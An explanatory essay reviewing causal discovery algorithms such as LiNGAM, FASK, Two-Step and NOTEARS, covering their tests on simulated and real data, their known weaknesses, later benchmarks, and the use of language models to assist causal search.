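Glymour and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause becomes harder to find as the data approach Gaussian. They ask whether errors are typically non-Gaussian enough to reveal it, and leave the question open. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (2014) also examines this question, in terms of how many observations are needed to offset nearly Gaussian noise.

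### Methods that always choose a direction

Researchers could tolerate this problem if the software warned them when the evidence was weak, but Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, find that it usually doesn't. Many programs measure how strongly the residuals depend on the predictor in each direction and report the direction with the weaker dependence.

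Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes tested DirectLiNGAM on simulated datasets of 3,000 observations in which X caused Y, with 100 datasets for each setting. When X was Gaussian and the noise slightly non-Gaussian, the method found the right direction in 96 datasets. When the noise was Gaussian too, it was right in 45, about as often as random guessing would be.

Mild curvature caused more errors. When Y depended on X through a power of 1.5 instead of a straight line, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction in all 100 datasets. Rerunning it on random resamples of the data, a common check on reliability, also gave the wrong direction every time. With larger samples, it chose the wrong direction more consistently. Curvature also weakens the argument from Cramér's theorem, which applies only if the effects are linear.

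Prakash and colleagues then chose three real datasets that looked roughly linear and had known causal directions. Two contained a ball's speed at an earlier and a later point on a track, and the third contained daily temperature and ozone measurements from a Swiss town. DirectLiNGAM inferred the wrong direction in all three. Three datasets are too few to estimate an error rate, but a researcher might reasonably have used the method in these cases.

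They address this by testing each direction separately, checking both that the model fits and that the residuals are independent of the predictor. If the tests reject only one direction, they conclude that the cause runs the other way. If the tests reject both, the model is probably wrong, and if they reject neither, the data cannot determine the direction. When the model's assumptions hold, this procedure can choose the wrong direction only by rejecting the right one, and the significance level limits how often that happens.

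With the mildly curved data, the tests rejected both directions in all 100 datasets. With Gaussian data, they rejected neither. With slightly non-Gaussian noise, the procedure found the right direction 70 times and, because of the added caution, gave no answer the other 30. On the real data, it was right about one ball track and gave no answer for the other two datasets. So far it handles only two variables, and its authors have not yet worked out how confounders and feedback affect it.

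### FASK, Two-Step and the Sachs proteins

The review's biological examples include two algorithms that use non-Gaussian noise and allow feedback loops. FASK (Fast Adjacency Skewness) finds most of its edges with PC's adjacency search, then uses skewness, or lopsidedness, to direct them. With each variable centred on zero, it calculates

r = E(XY) / √(E(X²) E(Y²))

first for the cases where X is above zero, then for those where Y is. If r is larger in the first group, FASK draws X → Y. The idea is that when a skewed X causes Y, extreme values of X pull Y along with them, whereas many extreme values of Y come from noise and have little to do with X. A separate test looks for pairs that affect each other.

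FASK's rule can fail when the distributions are symmetric. In the coin example, r is 0.71 when X is above zero and 1 when Y is above zero, so the rule would wrongly give Y → X. Two-Step does not need skewness. It first finds which variables are connected, often with a form of regression that shrinks weak effects to zero. It then runs ICA with the entries of B for unconnected pairs fixed at zero.

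Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, tried FASK on a well-known dataset that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. It records the levels of 11 proteins in 7,466 single cells, from nine experiments with different chemical treatments. Biologists already knew many of the connections between the proteins, so Ramsey and Andrews could calculate *precision*, the share of reported edges that are real, and *recall*, the share of real edges that the method reports.

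FASK had a precision of 84% and a recall of 80% against the expert graph, not counting the direction of the arrows. It reversed none of the expected arrows. The original analysis by Sachs and colleagues had a precision of 100% and a recall of 85%, with one arrow reversed, but it required averaging 500 models. Glymour and colleagues also compare FASK's result with an extended expert graph, which includes connections with weaker support. Against that graph, precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 64%.

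The review acknowledges that FASK missed the edge from Mek to Erk, part of one of the best-established pathways in the data. Ramsey and Andrews found almost no association between the two proteins within individual experimental conditions. When they made FASK more sensitive, it found the edge but in the wrong direction.

The result also depended on information about the experiments. Ramsey and Andrews added a variable for each treatment and specified that no protein could cause a treatment. With that information, FASK connected three pairs of proteins that the Sachs model leaves unconnected, and only one of those pairs was missing from the extended expert graph. Without it, FASK connected ten such pairs, five of them missing from the extended graph. So this success is weak evidence of how well FASK works on purely observational data.

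### Simulated brain scans

The largest test of the two algorithms is in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (2019), by Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues. Glymour and Zhang are among its six authors. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The study used simulated scans because nobody knows the true connections in a living human brain well enough to check the algorithms' results.

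On 18 small networks of up to ten brain regions, FASK and Two-Step had the best combination of precision and recall among the methods tested, with both figures averaging above 80% for directed edges. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues then ran only these two methods on larger networks based on the wiring of the macaque brain. The table gives precision and recall for finding connections, ignoring direction.

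| Network | Regions | Directed connections | FASK precision / recall | Two-Step precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned out | 28 | 52 | 78% / 84% | 74% / 82% |
| Long-range connections only | 67 | 161 | 95% / 24% | 97% / 84% |
| Long-range, with some inhibitory feedback | 67 | 161 | 94% / 22% | 97% / 81% |
| Full | 91 | 1,615 | 98% / 1% | 88% / 27% |

FASK's low recall probably comes from its adjacency search, which misses weak connections. The researchers had to make most connections in the larger networks very weak to keep the simulated signals stable, and they suggest that real connections may be stronger. FASK's recall on the long-range network rose to 58% with 20,000 time points instead of 5,000.

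The thinned-out network bears on a question the review left open about Gaussian data. Its connections were stronger and easier to find, but only 52% of Two-Step's arrows were correct, compared with 97% on the long-range network. FASK's figure fell from 95% to 75%. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues attribute these drops to the data being closer to Gaussian. The scans were simulated to resemble real ones, and their noise was too close to Gaussian for Two-Step to direct edges reliably.

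The review's summary is more favorable. Glymour and colleagues write that the two procedures "prove to have the best precision and recall", which fairly describes the results on the small networks. They add that Two-Step has "large recall losses" while FASK keeps good precision and recall. But on the long-range and full macaque networks, FASK lost most of its recall and Two-Step did much better. The comparison follows a sentence about measurement error and may refer only to that, since removing the simulated measurement noise improved Two-Step's results considerably and hardly changed FASK's. Still, Glymour and colleagues do not mention the macaque networks, so a biologist choosing between the two methods for a large network with weak connections could easily pick the wrong one.

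## The authors' advice and verdict, and the later record

Even a well-chosen algorithm can fail because of how the data were produced. Most of the methods described so far assume that every row of a dataset is an independent draw from the same causal system, and that every column holds the true values of its variable. Biological data often violate both assumptions. Glymour and colleagues describe the main problems and suggest remedies, some of which were only theoretical in 2019.

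### Problems with real data

The most common method for time series is Granger causality. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X helps to predict Y even when we already know the past of Y and of the other measured variables. This is very accurate if there are no confounders and the measurements keep pace with the signals. It fails when they are too far apart. Suppose X affects Y after one second, and Y affects Z a second later:

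- Y(t) = X(t − 1) + noise
- Z(t) = Y(t − 1) + noise

where X takes a new random value every second. If we measure every two seconds, the value of X that affects Y always falls between two measurements, so nothing we record predicts Y. But X still predicts Z two seconds later. Granger causality would tell us that X affects Z directly and that Y plays no part.

Other instruments average over long periods, so that a cause and its delayed effect appear to happen together. Functional MRI averages brain activity in roughly this way. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can still recover the true relations from either kind of data, but Glymour and colleagues describe the general problem of time series as "not close to solved".

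Measurement error creates false edges. In the chain X → Y → Z, where each effect equals its cause plus noise and X and the noise terms each have a variance of 1, controlling for Y reduces the correlation between X and Z from 0.58 to 0. If Y is measured with an error that also has a variance of 1, controlling for the measured value reduces the correlation only to 0.32. With enough data, PC will then join X and Z with a false edge. Kun Zhang and others have found conditions under which the data still determine all or part of the true graph, even when the size of the errors is unknown. Glymour and colleagues hoped that these results would lead to practical methods.

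Selection bias arises when a variable's value affects who or what enters the sample, as in the earlier example of the graduate students. The review recommends FCI and its relatives if selection bias or confounders are likely. If selection depends only on the effect, noise-based methods can still find the causal direction. Missing values can also lead to selection bias, because researchers who analyse only complete records condition on whatever made them complete. PC can instead leave out a row only from the tests that need its missing value. This keeps more data but can still produce false edges. A modified version of PC corrects these under certain assumptions about why the values are missing.

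Mixed populations can also produce false edges. If one strain of yeast has high levels of two proteins and another strain has low levels of both, the proteins will be correlated in the pooled data even if neither affects the other. When each population is linear and Gaussian, a program called Unmixer can sort the cases into groups, and the user can then add group membership to the search as a variable.

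Differences between populations can also help identify the causal direction. Suppose Y = X + noise and everything is Gaussian, so we cannot infer the direction from the noise. The noise has a variance of 1 in both of two populations, but X has a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The line that predicts Y from X has a slope of 1 in both, while the line that predicts X from Y has a slope of 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If X is the cause, only its distribution differs between the populations, whereas if Y were the cause, both its distribution and its effect on X would have to differ, in just the right combination. So X is probably the cause, provided separate parts of a causal system usually change independently.

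### The authors' advice and their verdict

Glymour and colleagues end with guidelines for users. The most important are these:

- Look at the distributions. Scatterplots can show whether relationships are linear, and a standard test can show whether variables are Gaussian. If they are both, LiNGAM cannot direct the edges.
- Check the preprocessing. Standard high-pass filtering of brain scans removes some or all of the non-Gaussianity, which the best algorithms for such data need.
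- Avoid converting continuous variables into categories unless the sample is very large, because this throws away much of the information.
- Supply known causes. In an experiment, for example, no outcome can cause the treatment. This improves precision and recall in some searches. Known causes can also serve as a test, if the user withholds them and sees whether the algorithm finds them.
- Try the algorithm and its settings on simulated data that resemble the real data.
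- Rerun the search on random resamples, and distrust results that vary widely.

Resampling shows how much the output depends on which cases happened to be in the sample, but stable results can still be wrong because a false assumption affects every resample alike. This is why DirectLiNGAM gave the same wrong direction every time in the tests on mildly curved data.

All this takes skill and time. According to the review, practical causal analysis "is not a matter of pressing a few buttons", and biologists had used the methods rather little. It describes many of the algorithms as poorly tested, some as bad implementations of good ideas, and some as "just plain poor". New ones appear almost monthly, but there are very few competent public tests of them. There is also no agreed way to choose settings such as PC's significance level or GES's complexity penalty, although these affect how many edges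 appear in the result.

The output generally has no confidence intervals, because searches like PC have no guaranteed error rate at any given sample size. Testing the finished graph as a whole rarely helps, because a search misses many weak effects. Together, these affect the data enough that a test will typically reject a large graph even if most of its edges are right.

### The case for simulation

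In their 2019 essay on evaluating discovery, Ramsey and colleagues propose another way to judge a search. They argue against the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that there are "no precisely describable methods of discovery". Discovery algorithms plainly exist, so the question for Ramsey and colleagues is whether anyone can have good reason to trust one.

A thousand variables can form more than 10^300,000 graphs if any two variables may each affect the other. Any graph a search picks from so many will almost certainly contain a mistake. Ramsey and colleagues compare this to an author who believes every statement in a book but also expects the book to contain errors. They therefore judge a graph by its precision and recall rather than by whether all of it is true.

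Calculating these requires knowing the true causes, which researchers rarely do. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes argue that researchers should therefore simulate data from a realistic model of their field, where the causes are known, and count how many the search finds. Background knowledge narrows what to simulate. In the brain, for example, connections are dense, feedback loops are common, and the signals are roughly linear and non-Gaussian. Astronomers similarly test programs that look for planets passing in front of stars by adding simulated stars with planets to real images and checking which of those planets the program detects.

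Simulations may misrepresent nature. Ramsey and colleagues admit that this has happened with methods for discovering gene regulation, where the simulations left out features of the measurement process that badly affected accuracy. They argue that ordinary experiments have a similar weakness, because experimenters also assume a mathematical model, often a linear one, and generalise to people who may differ from those they studied. The remedy in both cases is variety, which for simulations means many different structures and strengths of effect. They concede that people still choose the examples by hand, with no guarantee that these are representative.

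The comparison with experiments is only partly convincing. In an experiment, the real system produces the result, though the experimenter may misinterpret it. In a simulation, the researcher also builds the system, so a mistaken belief about the field can affect both the algorithm and its test. The essay's example also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of networks. The essay reports good results on small simulated brain networks but mentions the macaque networks without giving the results, which were much worse for FASK.

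Still, simulation can expose a method's weaknesses when nobody knows the true causes in real data. In *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic brain scans in which chosen variables change the volume of chosen regions. Five common discovery methods had trouble avoiding false connections when tested on these scans.

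### How simulated benchmarks gave away the answer

The review leaves out NOTEARS, a method that soon became very influential. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, who also worked at Carnegie Mellon, introduced it in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018), which turned the search for a graph into a continuous optimisation problem. NOTEARS puts the strengths of all possible arrows in a matrix W and, rather than adding or removing arrows one at a time, adjusts all the strengths together to minimise the squared error in predicting each variable from its causes.

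The difficulty is ruling out loops. NOTEARS does this with a smooth function that is zero exactly when there are none:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d

Here W ∘ W is W with each entry squared, and the matrix exponential, exp, adds up the contributions of paths of every length. The trace, tr, keeps only the paths that return to their starting point. Subtracting d, the number of variables, removes the paths of length zero. For two variables, with strength a for X → Y and b for Y → X, the formula gives 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Standard software can then search for the strengths that fit best while keeping h at zero.

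NOTEARS did very well on simulated data, and many researchers built on it. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden surveyed the new methods in *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) and noted that earlier reviews, including Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes's, had covered only the older kind of search.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald explained much of this success in the same year, in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise each have a variance of 1. The table gives the total squared error for each direction, which is the variance of the supposed cause plus the error in predicting the supposed effect.

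| Units | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| X multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
| Both variables scaled to a variance of 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

NOTEARS selects the direction with the lower error. In effect, it treats the variable that varies less as the cause, so its result depends on the units, as with the equal-variance assumption described earlier. If both variables have the same variance, the error is the same in both directions, and NOTEARS can't determine which is the cause.

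This rule works well in typical simulations, where variance tends to increase from causes to effects. Reisach and colleagues measured how often a variable varies less than the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. In their linear simulations, which resembled the usual benchmarks, the average was above 94%. They then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to predict each one from those before it, and it performed as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled the variables to equal variance, NOTEARS did far worse. PC, GES and DirectLiNGAM do not depend on the units in this way.

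In the Sachs protein data, the corresponding figure is 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the trick would be little help there. Even after simulated data are rescaled, the correlations between neighbours tend to grow along a chain of causes, which a program could exploit.

So the review's readers missed less than the early results for NOTEARS suggested. The episode also strengthens the objection to simulation. These benchmarks used randomly generated systems rather than the field-specific models that Ramsey and colleagues recommend, but a realistic simulation could also contain a clue that its designers did not think to look for.

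### Tests on real systems

In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), Brouillard, Squires and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024 to see how researchers were testing new methods. In the abstract, they complain that researchers test methods "only on simple synthetic toy datasets", but by their own count, 20% of the papers used only purely synthetic data and 62% used some real data.

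The real data were limited, though. About 80% of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer, and 35% of the papers with real data used only the Sachs proteins. (Karen Sachs is one of the review's authors.) Fewer than 10% checked whether a method could predict the effect of a new intervention, which is usually what users want to know. Even when the real data included interventions, 89% of studies did not use them for this.

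Biologists can now supply such data on a large scale. *CausalBench* (2022) uses more than 400,000 measurements from experiments that disrupt particular genes and record the activity of other genes in single cells. Nobody knows the complete true graph, so the benchmark judges methods against the experimental results. If a method reports that gene A affects gene B, one score measures how much B's activity shifts when A is disrupted. Another estimates how many real effects the method missed. In the first results, methods that used the interventions did no better than those that ignored them, and methods based on causal theory did no better than others. These results support the review's caution about biology. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *PACER* (2026).

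A physical device makes a cleaner test because its builders know how it works. In *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann describe two computer-controlled devices they built for this purpose. They checked the causal graph of each by experiment. One device is a tunnel containing a coloured light source and sensors.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) reports a search on 40,000 measurements from this tunnel. The ten variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and seven sensor readings. In a quarter of the data, a program made green depend on red, and blue on green. In each of the other three quarters, the researchers set one colour independently, without telling the algorithm which. The search found all 23 true links and four false ones, a precision of 85% and a recall of 100%. This is an impressive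 result under favourable conditions. The system was small, the sample was large, and the figures come from the setting that gave the sparsest graph.

Results across many systems are much weaker. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. The table gives some of their average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 only if both are perfect. Each dataset had 1,000 observations and no interventions.

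| Method | Random systems | Models of everyday processes | Systems with scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES, an extension of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

By this measure, NOTEARS is no better than putting the variables in a random order and running regressions, although it makes fewer than half as many edge errors in total. More data would not solve the problem, because in a separate test with 30 variables, most of the improvement came by 1,000 observations and the scores levelled off after 2,000.

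FoundCause is one of a new family of neural networks trained on huge numbers of simulated systems with known graphs to predict the graph behind a new dataset. Li and colleagues warn that such models may do well partly because the test systems resemble their training data. On 13 real datasets without interventions, FoundCause's score fell to 0.21, and the best method, another pretrained network, scored only 0.39. Experts drew up many of the reference graphs for these datasets, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct. Even so, a method's ranking on simulated data poorly predicted its ranking on real data.

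Statisticians also regard the problem as open. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve challenges for research on causation. One is reliable, scalable causal discovery, and another is benchmarks.

### Help from language models

Statistical searches don't use the names of the variables, but a language model can. It may correctly answer that smoking causes lung disease, for instance, even if the data cannot determine the direction. The risk is that it will give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

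To limit this risk, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, run three searches, including PC and GES, and accept whatever all three agree on. They ask the language model about 30 of the agreed pairs to estimate its reliability. For the disputed pairs, they consult the model only if its answer could change the outcome, and weight that answer based on the estimate. They also ask about each direction twice, with the variables in both orders, and ignore inconsistent answers.

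On a network of 76 variables, the three searches gave the same answer for 96.6% of the pairs, and 99.6% of those shared answers were right. These percentages are high partly because most pairs in the network have no edge, which is easy to agree on. The final graph had 28 missing, extra or reversed edges, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model.

The network is a public benchmark, so the language model may have seen the answer in training. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) raise this concern about networks from the same collection in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They also tested whether language models could help choose an algorithm, another task the review leaves to users. Eight models predicted a range for how well PC, FCI, LiNGAM and NOTEARS would perform on 13 datasets. The ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time,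 compared with 36.5% for random ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 39.4%. Newer models have since replaced it, but on this evidence researchers should still follow the review's advice and test the algorithms themselves.
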